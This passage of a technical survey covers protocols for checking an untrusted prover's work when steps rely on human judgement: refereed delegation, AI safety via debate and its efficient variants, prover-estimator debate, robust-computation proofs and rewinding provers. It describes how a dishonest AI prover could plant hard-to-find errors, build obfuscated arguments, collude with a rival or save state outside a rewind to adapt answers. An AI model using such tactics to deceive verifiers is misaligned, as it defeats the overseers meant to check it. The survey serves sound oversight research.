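Weaker patterns help less. Suppose a program correctly predicts the lawyer's verdict for 99% of clauses. It will misjudge about ten of the 1,000 clauses, and nobody knows which ones. The verifier could concentrate on clauses where the program is unsure, which would probably catch many honest mistakes. But a dishonest model could put the fault in a clause that the program confidently approves.

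A reviewer who accepts clause 412 because similar clauses were fine is estimating what errors usually look like. That may be sensible for everyday work, but it gives up soundness. Soundness requires a pattern that the lawyer's judgement always follows, even on clauses written to exploit exceptions.

### Algebrisation

In *Algebrization*, Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson study oracles with one very strong kind of pattern. They propose that when theorists test whether a result survives an oracle A, the simulating machine should also have access to a low-degree extension of A. A result that survives in this form algebrises. In the example with three features, the verifier could then query the value at (5, 10, 3) directly.

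The sum-check protocol works again if the verifier can query a low-degree extension of the oracle. For every oracle A, such a verifier can check all the claims in PSPACE^A. Fortnow had earlier shown that any oracle can be built into a larger one that includes the values of its own extensions, and that IP and PSPACE are equal relative to the larger oracle. He took this as evidence that the results on interactive proofs fail to relativise because they use algebra. Aaronson and Wigderson instead wanted to show that even these algebraic techniques are too weak to prove that P ≠ NP.

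Human judgement poses a difficulty because its extension can do far more than the person can. Modulo 101, the number 51 acts as one half, because 2 × 51 = 102, which leaves a remainder of 1. At the point (51, 51, 51), all eight of the lawyer's answers therefore have the same weight, one eighth, so multiplying the extension's value there by eight gives the number of combinations the lawyer approves. With a larger prime and ten-bit labels for the clauses, a single question of this kind would reveal how many of the 1,000 clauses the lawyer approves. *On Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments in Relativized Worlds*, by Chen, Chiesa and Spooner, gives a similar example, in which adding one entry to an oracle's table replaces 2^m questions with one.

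A lawyer would have to read every clause to answer such a question, and would then no longer need the protocol. Asking for a score from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no wouldn't help, because the scores would express degrees of approval, while the verifier needs numbers that satisfy an exact equation involving every other answer the lawyer would give.

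## Debate between two provers: a rival points to the error

A lawyer can't supply the extra values that the algebra needs, but a second prover can make them unnecessary. A rival who has done the same work can find a false step and will point it out if winning depends on it. The verifier then has to check only that step.

### Refereed delegation

Suppose a client gives the same long computation to two rented computers and they return different answers. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) shows how the client can find the right answer with little work, as long as one of the computers is honest. In this method, called refereed delegation, the client acts as the referee.

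Both computers start from the same input but end with different results, so there must be a step where they first disagree on the contents of memory. Each computer builds a hash tree over its memory, like the tree that commits a prover to a PCP, and the tree's 32-byte root commits the computer to the full contents. The referee finds the step by comparing these roots at a few points in the computation.

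Take the write-up with a million lines and one false value. Alice, who is dishonest, wrote 318,205 on line 400,000, and Bob, who is honest, wrote the correct value, 318,204. The memory holds everything written so far, and the referee asks both for their roots at these points:

- After line 500,000 the roots differ, so the dispute began in the first half.
- After line 250,000 they match, so it began between lines 250,000 and 500,000.
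- After line 375,000 they match again.
- After line 437,500 they differ.

Each question halves the stretch in dispute. After at most 20 questions, the referee knows that the two provers agree up to line 399,999 and first disagree at line 400,000. It asks Alice for the two lines that line 400,000 cites, with the strings that connect them to the agreed root. She can't substitute other values for those lines unless she finds a hash collision. The referee does one addition or multiplication, gets 318,204 and rules against her. It has read about 40 roots and a few kilobytes of supporting strings.

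Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, calculate how much work the referee and the computers do for a computation with t steps and s words of memory. For a fixed hash length, the referee's work grows with log t + log s. If the computers' results match, each computer does little more than the original computation, since the only extra work is hashing its final memory.

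One honest computer is enough to get the right answer here, because it wins every dispute it enters, whereas a majority vote works only if most of the computers are honest. A dishonest party can still cause delay by entering under many false names. Nehab and Teixeira therefore organise the disputes as a tournament, in which the honest party's effort grows with the logarithm of the number of false claims.

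*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to neural networks. When two companies disagree about the result of a training run, the referee first finds the training step where their results diverged, then the single operation within that step. The referee recomputes only this operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. If the companies keep 20 checkpoints at each level of the search, they can settle a dispute by repeating less than 6% of the training.

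Refereed delegation takes far less computation than a SNARK. Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the original computation, which is more than the rough estimate for zkLLM above. Refereed delegation takes less than ten times as much, including the second computer's work.

The honest parties must get exactly the same result, so rounding differences between chips are a problem here too. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order of the additions, which made a small Llama language model about 60% slower. The method also can't help if every party is dishonest. If their answers differ, the referee will expose all but one party and accept the last one's false answer. If they all give the same false answer, there is no dispute to settle.

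*Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the journal version, describes a working prototype for Windows programs and a single-round protocol for certain shallow circuits. That protocol uses arithmetisation, so it doesn't carry over to human judgement. *Refereed Learning* (2025) applies the idea to comparing AI models, using two competing provers, one of which is honest.

The search needs no algebra. If the disputed step is a question to the lawyer, the referee asks the lawyer. For the contract with 1,000 clauses, an honest rival names clause 412, and the referee asks about only that clause instead of at least 667 clauses.

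### Debate decides PSPACE

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other in a zero-sum game. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say has to be tested for each use.

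"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument and omits everything else about the two places. If both debaters argue as well as possible, the result reflects all the arguments they could have made, much as one game between strong players is evidence about which opening move was better.

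To state this mathematically, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a verifier that runs in polynomial time. Without debate, the verifier can decide the questions in P. If Alice may make one statement, it can decide those in NP, because her statement can be a certificate. If Bob may reply, it can decide whether some plan survives every objection. If the number of turns is polynomial in n and both play optimally, it can decide every question in PSPACE. The proof is short because theorists already knew how to turn every such question into a game that the first player can win exactly when the answer is "yes", and Alice and Bob can play that game as their debate.

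For example, suppose Alice claims there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are really 168. She also has to say how many there are below 500, and correctly answers 95. Her answers imply 74 primes between 500 and 999, but there are 73, so Bob challenges that half. She splits it again, and after about ten rounds she is defending a false claim about a single number, such as "999 is prime". The verifier checks it and finds that 999 = 27 × 37. For the primes below 2^300, the debate would take about 300 rounds.

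The same halving works for any computation with limited memory. This is Chang and colleagues' protocol from the previous section, except that Bob chooses which half to check, where before a coin flip decided. If the result is wrong, an honest Bob therefore always leads the verifier to a false step. A computer with 300 bits of memory can run for about 10^90 steps before it has to repeat itself, and a debate about that run takes about 300 rounds.

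The result relativises because the protocol does not depend on how a step works internally. If the last step is an oracle query, the verifier makes that query itself. Two competing provers can therefore establish every claim in PSPACE relative to any oracle.

The provers, however, may have to do an enormous amount of work. Alice needs to know the true number of primes below 2^300 to defend it, and the best method Irving and colleagues cite for counting them takes roughly 2^150 steps. They describe their theorem as an analogy and don't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

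### Debate with provers of limited power

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, looked for protocols in which the honest prover does little more work than the original computation requires. The prover on the correct side must have an honest strategy that wins with probability above one half, even against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power. The verifier should take much less time than the provers and ask a person as few questions as possible.

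Their simplest protocol has three steps:

- Alice writes out the whole computation, including every answer she says the person would give.
- Bob names one line that he says is wrong, and the lines it depends on.
- The verifier reads those lines and checks the step, asking the person if the step is a question of judgement.

If Alice's result is false, at least one line is wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the computation himself. If her result is true and she has written it out honestly, any line he names will pass the check. If two AI systems reviewed a contract this way, both would go through every clause, but a lawyer would judge only the disputed one.

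The verifier must be able to pick out a few lines without reading the rest, and in some protocols it also questions copies of a prover separately. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced this technique, called cross-examination. With a language model, the verifier can do this by removing the earlier messages and asking the question again.

The table gives the resource bounds that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved, omitting constant factors. T is the number of steps, S is the amount of memory, and l is the length of a question to the person. K measures how sensitive the result is to changes in the person's answers.

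| Protocol | Time for an honest prover | Time for the verifier | Questions to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed judgements, halving | T log T | S log T | A constant number |
| Fixed judgements, cross-examination | T log T | l log T | A constant number |
| Random judgements, cross-examination | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The results also cover cases in which Alice has to find the solution herself. She supplies a plan and a justification for it, and the debate is then over the computation that checks the justification. Both must be short enough to write out in full, and a patient person must in principle be able to check all of it. The theorems don't cover conclusions that an AI system reaches but can't support with such a written argument.

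People answer a constant number of questions in each debate. During training, the provers also need to know how people would answer all the other questions, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume the provers have learned this from earlier training. After training, the debate runs without people, and a user trusts Alice's answer if Bob raises no objection.

### When the same question gets different answers

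Two lawyers may disagree about a clause, and one lawyer may judge it differently from one day to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this as an oracle that answers each question "yes" with a fixed probability. No single answer is correct, so Alice now writes down the probability of a "yes".

In their example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice reviews the published studies. For one study, she estimates that three-quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, the verifier asks a sample of raters. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

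The review still needs a definite answer at each step before it can continue. Alice might choose whichever answer suited her if she were allowed to, so she and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and drop any whole-number part, which makes the result random if either of them is honest. If the result is at most the probability Alice gave, the answer counts as "yes".

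Small errors in these probabilities can add up over many steps, so the theorem limits their effect on the outcome. If every probability changes by at most δ, the probability of the final result must change by less than Kδ.

K depends on the task. If the procedure asks a lawyer whether one randomly chosen clause is acceptable, K is about 1. If a contract with 1,000 clauses passes only when a lawyer approves all of them, K is about 1,000. In that case, reducing each clause's chance of approval from 100% to 99.9% would reduce the contract's chance of passing from 100% to about 37%.

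The number of human judgements grows with K², so the method saves questions only if K is much smaller than the square root of T. For that contract, K² is a million, so the lawyer could judge all 1,000 clauses many times with fewer questions. The constant factor is also large. With the published protocol's numbers, settling one dispute takes about 20 million judgements even for K = 1, because the verifier has to measure a probability to within 1/600. A more careful analysis could reduce this figure, but a measurement that precise would still take tens of thousands of answers.

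Under the theorem, honest provers win with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate raises this probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalised the result in Lean, with somewhat different constants. They leave open what happens if the provers predict human answers only approximately, or if people answer some questions wrongly.

### How many bits does the verifier need to read?

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measured a different resource. In their setup, a function f takes n bits and returns 0 or 1. Alice argues that the output is 0, Bob argues that it is 1, and they take turns writing bits. The verifier reads some bits of the input and the debate, choosing each one based on the bits it has already read, and then decides who is right.

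The debate is valid if, for every input, the prover defending the true answer can always win. The debate query complexity of f is the smallest number of bits that a verifier needs to read in any valid debate about f, however long the debate is.

If a circuit for f has s gates, each with at most two inputs, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. For a million gates, this comes to about 23:

- Alice writes down the value of every gate.
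- Bob names one gate. The verifier reads its label, which takes 20 bits.
- The verifier reads the value Alice gave for this gate and the values she gave for its two inputs, which takes 3 bits.
- Bob wins if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, or if he named the output gate and its value is 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

If f is 0 on this input, Alice writes the true values and Bob has no error to point to. If f is 1, Alice either writes 1 as the output, which Bob can point out, or writes a wrong value for some gate, and Bob names that gate.

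Another protocol works better for very shallow circuits of AND and OR gates. Suppose the output is an AND gate that Alice claims is 0. If she is right, at least one of its inputs is 0, and she points to one. If this input comes from an OR gate and Bob thinks it is 1, he points to an input of that gate that he thinks is 1. They continue down to a bit of the original input. The verifier reads that bit and one bit for each level of the circuit, so it reads 11 bits for a circuit of depth 10.

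### The same method applied to the verifier

The same method compresses any debate with a polynomial-time verifier. The provers first hold their debate. Alice then writes out every gate of the verifier's calculation, and Bob names one that is wrong. The new verifier checks only this gate instead of doing the whole calculation. The original calculation has a polynomial number of gates, so the new verifier reads a number of bits proportional to log n.

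Since debate decides PSPACE, every question in PSPACE can be decided with on the order of log n bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a converse, so the questions that need about this many bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, the class of questions that a computer with polynomial memory can decide when given an extra text of polynomial length. This text may depend on n but not on anything else about the input.

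The converse holds because reading so few bits limits where the verifier can look. After each bit, it has two possible next places to read, so a verifier that reads ℓ bits can look at fewer than 2^ℓ places over all possible debates. If ℓ is a·log₂ n, that is fewer than n^a places. The provers can leave out the rounds that the verifier could never look at, which makes the debate polynomial in length. A table of what the verifier does in each case is also short enough to serve as the extra text.

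The same counting gives a lower bound. If every input bit can affect f, the verifier must be able to look at any of the n bits, so it has to read at least log₂(n + 1) of them. For an input of a million bits, this is 20. To find whether the number of 1s in such an input is odd, a circuit needs just under a million gates that each compare two bits. The verifier therefore needs to read between 20 and 23 bits for this problem.

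Randomness doesn't help much, because a verifier that may be wrong a third of the time still has to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits. Suppose two inputs differ only at position i and have different answers. The provers can produce one debate that fits both, with Alice arguing honestly about one input and Bob about the other. A verifier that doesn't read position i can't tell the inputs apart, so it is wrong on one of them. If it reads fewer than log₂ n − 3 bits, fewer than an eighth of the positions are ones it might read. On pairs that differ at any other position, it is wrong half the time, so its overall error is at least 7/16. Choosing which places to read at random doesn't change this.

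Brown-Cohen and colleagues also showed how to replace a randomized verifier that reads q bits with one that makes no random choices. For an input of n bits and a debate of k rounds, the new verifier reads fewer than q + log₂(2k + n) + 10 bits. For debates of length polynomial in n, randomness therefore saves at most a number of bits proportional to log n.

Proving a slightly higher lower bound would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. If someone showed that the judge must read at least log₂ n + 6 bits to decide some problem in NP, every circuit for that problem would need at least 8n gates. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the best bound known for a specific problem in NP is about 5n.

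### Bits read and minutes of human time

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that checking takes only around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however hard the problem is. This figure leaves out a constant factor. If the original verifier's circuit has n³ gates, their proof gives a bound of 63 queries.

More importantly, a count of bits is a poor guide to how long a person will need. In the million-gate example, 20 of the 23 bits are an address that a program can follow, so the person would check only a single gate, which takes a moment. But the disputed step in a contract might be whether clause 412 conflicts with the forty pages of definitions it relies on, which could take a lawyer a whole day to answer. The result also assumes that the verifier follows a fixed procedure, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the effort needed to answer questions about human values as an open problem.

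The paper lists other limits. The protocols assume that the provers have unlimited computing power. In the 23-bit protocol, each prover only has to evaluate the circuit, but for a hard question in PSPACE the work may be exponential. The provers also have to know the verifier's exact procedure, because Alice writes out its gates. Nobody can do this for a person, and a language model acting as the verifier may be too opaque for the provers to use its structure. No one had shown that debates between real language models follow the same logarithmic rule.

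### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Every protocol so far requires Bob to be honest when Alice lies, and to be able to find her error. If one prover wins only when the other loses, Bob has a reason to expose her, but he may still be unable to. If he can't find the error, or if the two cooperate, the verifier accepts Alice's false claim.

Debate works well when Bob can follow a problem to its source. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. Bob says that a function in Alice's code returns a wrong value, and she traces the code to show that it doesn't. He challenges one call to a software library, and she cites its documentation. He replies that the live system uses a different version. The person then only has to look up which version the system uses.

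In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported on debates between people, with human judges. They improved the rules several times, but dishonest debaters could still make arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they called the obfuscated-arguments problem. They had no solution and thought the problem might be an important limit on debate, according to BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, an audio version of the report.

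The standard example uses prime numbers. Let x be the product of two secret 1,000-digit primes. Both provers know from a quick test, Miller–Rabin, that x is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor. Alice nevertheless claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which one, he would have to make progress on factoring x. If he picks a range at random, he is probably wrong, and Alice divides that range into ten more. After about 1,000 rounds, the verifier checks one number and finds that it doesn't divide x.

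Bob would win with a small number such as 8,051 by finding the factor 83, but with a large one he can't find a factor and loses, although both provers know he is right. He could show the verifier the failed primality test instead, but most subjects have no such test, only a well-founded suspicion that something is wrong. The verifier can't side with Bob whenever he claims there is an error he can't locate, because Bob could then defeat any long, correct argument.

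Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument, which she can't do for 10^1000 possible factors. If she can write it out, an honest Bob can read it line by line and find the error. But the provers can no longer discuss a small part of an argument that is too long to write down.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then designed a protocol in which Bob only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the error. Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

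- Alice gives her answer to the main question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer to the question is "yes".
- Alice says whether Bob's last probability was too high, too low or about right. She then divides the claim into a small number q of subclaims.
- Bob gives a joint probability distribution for the subclaims, which says how likely each combination of true and false is.
- The protocol draws one combination from Bob's distribution and works out whether the larger claim would be true. If the result differs from his earlier probability in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points, and if it differs in the other direction, she loses points.
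- Alice chooses a subclaim, and they repeat this for d rounds. At the end, a person judges a single small claim, and the protocol compares the answer with Bob's last probability in the same way.

Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 numbers divides x, and neither prover can tell which. Alice claims that none of them does, and Bob gives this claim a probability of 0. When she divides the numbers into ten blocks of 100, he says that each block is equally likely to contain the factor, so he gives each a 90% chance of having none. In the next round he gives each block of ten a 99% chance, and finally each single number 99.9%.

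Bob's estimates are consistent, so Alice can't expect to gain anything by predicting errors in them. At the last step, she can say that his estimate of 99.9% is too low. She gains 0.001 points if the number doesn't divide x and loses 0.999 if it does. The number divides x in one debate out of a thousand, so she gains nothing on average. In the earlier kind of debate, she would have won 999 times out of 1,000.

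### The stability condition

This method makes it harder for an honest Alice to win. Suppose x really is prime and a dishonest Bob gives the same estimates. Alice is sure to gain 0.001 at the last step, only slightly more than the liar gained, so it would take a very large number of debates to tell the two apart.

The theorem therefore requires Alice's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for any ε, whenever the answers to its subclaims are random and each is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. The claim about ten blocks is only 10-stable. If one block, chosen at random, is wrong, each block has a 10% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is always wrong. Similarly, if a contract needs all 1,000 of its clauses to be right and Alice divides it into those clauses, her argument has ρ = 1,000.

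Arguments from many separate pieces of evidence are more stable. Suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug works, and 400 of 600 do. At least 100 of those 400 would have to be wrong for the claim to fail. Even if someone chose the 100 at random every time, each of the 400 would be wrong with probability 1/4, so ρ is 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should in any case distrust an argument that depends precisely on many uncertain judgements.

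The protocol rewards an honest Alice only if the points at stake grow by a factor of ρ in each round. A dishonest Bob may start with a false estimate and move gradually towards the truth. The growing stakes ensure that when his estimates conflict with each other or with the person's answer, Alice gains more than she has lost so far.

### What the theorem proves

The main theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness.** If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points on average, whatever Bob does.
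- **Soundness.** For every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who holds her average to at most Pr[Alice's answer is correct]/ρ^(d+1) + η.

Here η is a small error that the designer chooses. Soundness doesn't need stability, so making her argument unstable doesn't help Alice defend a false claim. But a true claim may fail if she knows only unstable arguments for it, even when both provers know it is true.

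With ten subclaims in each of five rounds, Bob would find a single hidden error in one debate out of 100,000 if he picked subclaims at random. If the argument is 4-stable, the new protocol gives a useful training signal after roughly 4^5, or about 1,000, debates.

Bob's computing needs are modest in one sense, because his work is a fixed multiple of Alice's. But the size of the circuit he needs grows with

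q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η².

For q = 10, the factor 2^(3q) alone is about a billion, so Alice can use only a few subclaims at a time. The error η also has to be smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1) for the theorem to be useful, which makes the circuit even larger.

The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to find him. It starts with a Bob who considers all answers equally likely and corrects him whenever Alice could tell his estimates from the truth. He needs only a limited number of corrections, which keeps his circuit small. But each correction uses the true answers, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge would take exponential time to compute. So it is an open question whether ordinary training would produce a good enough Bob.

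A second theorem covers the result of training. It assumes that Alice fixes her strategy first, Bob responds as well as he can, and neither could do much better. If the conditions hold on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. For the theorem to guarantee 95% correct answers with ρ = 4 and five rounds, Alice's argument can be unstable on only about two questions in a million, and the same limit applies to questions with subclaims she can't answer.

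An earlier version of the paper defined the stability condition in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and joined as co-authors of the version dated July 2026.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't know whether stability is necessary, or which real problems have stable arguments. One possibility is to use Lean proofs for exact mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest. Their guarantee is about averages, so the points from a single debate don't show whether its answer is right. They also want better protection against people who are consistently wrong about some kinds of question, and against provers who hide information in the subclaims they choose.

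## One untrusted prover: robust computations, rewinding and signed answers

Debate protects the verifier only if one of the two provers is honest and can find the other's errors. Chen and colleagues doubt that this is realistic, since debate also requires two AI systems of equal ability. Three papers from 2026 describe ways to use a single untrusted prover to check a computation that relies on human judgement. No such method can work for every computation, because a verifier can't find the one bad clause in a 1,000-clause contract without asking the lawyer about most of the clauses. Each paper therefore adds an assumption about the task, the prover's machine or the people who give the judgements.

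### Robust computations

Chen and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) assume that the computation is ε-robust, meaning that changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes its output.

For example, suppose a company asks an AI system whether most of its 10,000 form letters are clear to an ordinary reader. The oracle is a reader who judges one letter at a time and would find 6,000 of them clear. At least 1,000 of the reader's answers would have to change before "most" stopped being true, so the result is robust for any ε below 10%.

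The prover writes down every question and the answer it says the reader would give. If the claimed result is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong, because a record with fewer wrong answers would still lead to the true result. If only 4,000 letters are clear, a prover who claims a majority must falsify at least 1,001 answers.

The verifier picks k entries at random and asks the reader those questions. As with random lines of a write-up, the chance that it misses every false answer is at most (1 − ε)^k, which is below 14% when k = 2/ε. For ε = 10%, that means 20 questions, and 60 questions reduce the chance to about 0.2%.

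The verifier must also confirm, without reading the whole record, that the record leads to the claimed result. An ordinary interactive proof or cryptographic argument can show this, because the rest of the computation doesn't use the oracle.

### When later questions depend on earlier answers

In the example, the verifier knows all 10,000 questions from the start. For such cases, Chen and colleagues use an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of the record. The verifier has no reliable copy of the record, so it has to ask the prover for those entries. It checks each answer with the oracle, and the prover uses an ordinary interactive proof to show that each question is the right one.

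This last step fails when questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose a lawyer first decides which of 10,000 emails concern a merger. The computation then sorts the chosen emails into groups of ten and asks the lawyer about each group. If one wrong answer in the first round leaves out an email, every later group shifts by one.

To check a question about a group, the verifier would need the first-round answers, which it can't read in full. Another proof of proximity would show only that the question fits some list close to the true first-round list. Many lists are that close, and they lead to very different groups. The prover could wait to see which entries the verifier requests and then choose the list that suits it.

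Chen and colleagues prevent this by having the prover send a checksum of each round's record at the start. They design the checksum so that two different lists never share one checksum if both are close to the true list. This is a mathematical fact, so it holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

If at most one entry may be wrong, two numbers are enough: the sum of the entries, and the sum after multiplying each entry by its position. For the answers 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, these are 3 and 1 + 3 + 4 = 8. Changing the second answer gives 4 and 10, and changing the fifth gives 4 and 13. In general, the checksum needs about two numbers for every entry that may be wrong, so it needs about 200 for 10,000 answers if 1% may be wrong.

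A dishonest prover can still use a slightly wrong list, but it has to choose the list before it sees any questions. The parties then work backwards from the last round. Each proof of proximity leaves the verifier with a few questions, whose answers it confirms through a proof about the earlier rounds. The first round depends only on the input, so the verifier can check it with an ordinary interactive proof.

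The definition of robustness also has to allow for early errors that change later questions. An answer counts as wrong only if it differs from the oracle's answer to the question actually asked, so a correct answer to a changed question doesn't count as another error.

### The four protocols

The table lists the protocols of Chen and colleagues, omitting constant and logarithmic factors. The computation makes ℓ oracle queries in d rounds, its circuit has depth D, and its input has length n.

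| Setting | Sound against | Questions the verifier asks the oracle | Time for the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, one round of questions | Any prover | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n |
| Robust, several rounds | Any prover | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust, several rounds, with a hash tree | Provers with limited computing power | 1/ε | 1/ε + n |
| Low-degree oracle | Provers with limited computing power | 1 | n |

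For a million judgements, ε = 1% and a circuit of depth 30, the term εℓD is 300,000 before any logarithmic factors. A machine can do this much work, but the saving over running the computation may be small if each judgement takes little work.

The hash tree removes that term. The prover commits to its whole record with a single root and uses Kilian's protocol to show that the record leads to the claimed result. The verifier then opens 2/ε random entries, or 200 for ε = 1%, and asks the oracle about each. This protocol needs no checksums, because the root already commits the prover to every round.

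The last protocol doesn't require robustness at all. It requires the oracle to be a polynomial of low degree over a finite field. Suppose the oracle squares numbers modulo 101, and the computation asks it about 3 and then about 5. The prover finds a polynomial that passes through the questions, G(z) = 2z + 1, so that G(1) = 3 and G(2) = 5. The answers then lie on

F(z) = (2z + 1)² = 4z² + 4z + 1,

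which gives F(1) = 9 and F(2) = 25. The prover commits to both polynomials and shows that these questions and answers lead to the claimed result. The verifier picks a random number u, asks the oracle about G(u), and compares its answer with F(u).

To claim that the second answer is 26, the prover has to commit to a different polynomial in place of F. Two such polynomials agree at no more than two of the 101 points, so one question almost always exposes the lie. With a large enough field, this works just as well for one wrong answer among millions. The polynomial commitments rely on the hardness of a lattice problem.

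G(u) is usually not the answer to any question that would come up in the computation. A lawyer can't supply it, just as a lawyer can't judge a clause with the value 5 for a liability cap. Chen and colleagues suggest using a database as the oracle, since every table of answers has a low-degree extension. But someone trustworthy has to compute values of that extension, and each value can depend on every entry in the database. They regard the protocol as a first step towards handling oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

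### Rewinding the prover

In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai, Rothblum and Xi reduce these requirements by using the fact that people who run an AI model on their own machine can save its state and restore it later. The restored model has no record of anything that happened after the save. The paper calls a protocol that uses this ability a rewindable interactive proof.

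A probabilistically checkable proof works only if the prover fixes the document before it sees the questions. With rewinding, the prover computes the document in memory, and the verifier then saves the prover's state. The verifier asks about one place in the document, restores the saved state, and asks about another. Each answer can depend only on the saved state and a single question, so the answers behave like a fixed document. The prover doesn't have to send the document or build a hash tree over it.

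Without rewinding, the verifier could ask a separate copy of the prover one of the same questions, but that catches a prover that adapts its answers only if the verifier happens to pick a revealing question. With 64 questions, a test that rejects false claims two-thirds of the time with rewinding might reject them only about 1% of the time without it.

The protocol for robust computations works as follows:

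- The prover runs the computation and encodes the values of all its gates, including the oracle's answers, in an error-correcting code.
- The verifier reads a few places of this encoding, and of further documents that the prover computes in response to random numbers. This shows that the encoding is close to that of a record that leads to the claimed result.
- The verifier picks about 1.8/ε of the oracle's answers at random. With the prover's help, it recovers each of these answers and its question from the encoding, then asks the oracle.

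A false result passes with probability at most 1/3, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. Thirteen runs, each starting from the same saved state, reduce that probability to less than one in a million.

The honest prover's time is proportional to the size of the circuit, as long as 1/ε is not too large. Apart from logarithmic factors, the verifier's time grows only with the lengths of the input and output and with 1/ε, so it no longer includes the term εℓD. But unless the circuit has a short, regular description, the verifier first has to read the whole circuit and store a summary, which takes about as long as running the computation once. Unlike the summary in the protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues, this one can be reused for any number of inputs.

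Guan and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the prover can store anything outside the saved state. A model that could write to a file or send a message before being restored could later use that record to learn the earlier questions and adapt its answers. A developer who runs a model on a sealed machine may be able to rule this out, but a customer who reaches the model over the internet cannot rewind it.

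### An experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a small classifier, not a person. It took six random bright pixels from an image and predicted whether they came from a given digit, such as a 5. It identified the digit correctly from only 59.4% of these samples, so the computation queried it on many samples from the same image and took the majority answer.

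They used 50 images and increased the number of views from 2^8 to 2^26, or about 67 million. They could calculate the robustness of each computation exactly, and the median ε stayed between 0.30 and 0.32. The verifier therefore needed a median of about 76 queries at every size to keep its chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion.

| Views | Median queries by the verifier | Time to run the computation | Verifier's time, compared with running it | Prover's time, compared with running it |
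|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^8 | 76 | 0.064 microseconds | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| 2^16 | 76 | 14.9 microseconds | 46 times | 117 times |
| 2^22 | 76 | 0.95 milliseconds | 1.17 times | 61 times |
| 2^26 | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 times | 59 times |

The verifier became faster than running the computation at about seven million views. This comparison understates the protocol's advantage, because the classifier's answers had been computed in advance and each query was just a table lookup. If each query took a person one minute, asking all 67 million would take more than 120 years without a break, while asking 80 would take 80 minutes.

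In that case, though, an honest prover would have to know how the person would answer all 67 million questions. It would probably have to predict the answers, as the provers in doubly-efficient debate do. If 1% of its predictions were wrong, at least one of 76 checks would fail in about 53% of runs, and the verifier would reject a correct result. If the verifier instead allowed up to eight mismatches, it would almost never reject this prover and would still reject a record with 30% false answers more than 99.9% of the time.

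In a second experiment, Guan and colleagues took the proof inside Flock, the system for proving hash computations, and replaced its cryptography with rewinding. The prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. For about a million steps of the hash function, its time fell from 19.8 seconds to 10.6. It no longer had to build hash trees or encode parts of the document that the verifier never read. It could also use smaller numbers, since a prover can't retry in private when the verifier is watching.

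The paper describes the experiments as a proof of concept and lists several limitations. The experiments used only images whose smallest computation had an ε of at least 1/8, so the results don't show how common robustness is. The protocol also doesn't count the work of restoring the prover, although each restore of a real model means copying its state.

More importantly, a verifier could settle a simple majority vote without a prover by querying the classifier on roughly as many random views. The prover becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and these computations did neither.

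### Signed answers

Neither robustness nor rewinding helps with the contract that one bad clause can ruin. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız propose that whoever gives a judgement should sign it digitally. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but anyone with the matching public key can check. Chiesa and Eran Tromer used signatures this way for random oracles in 2010.

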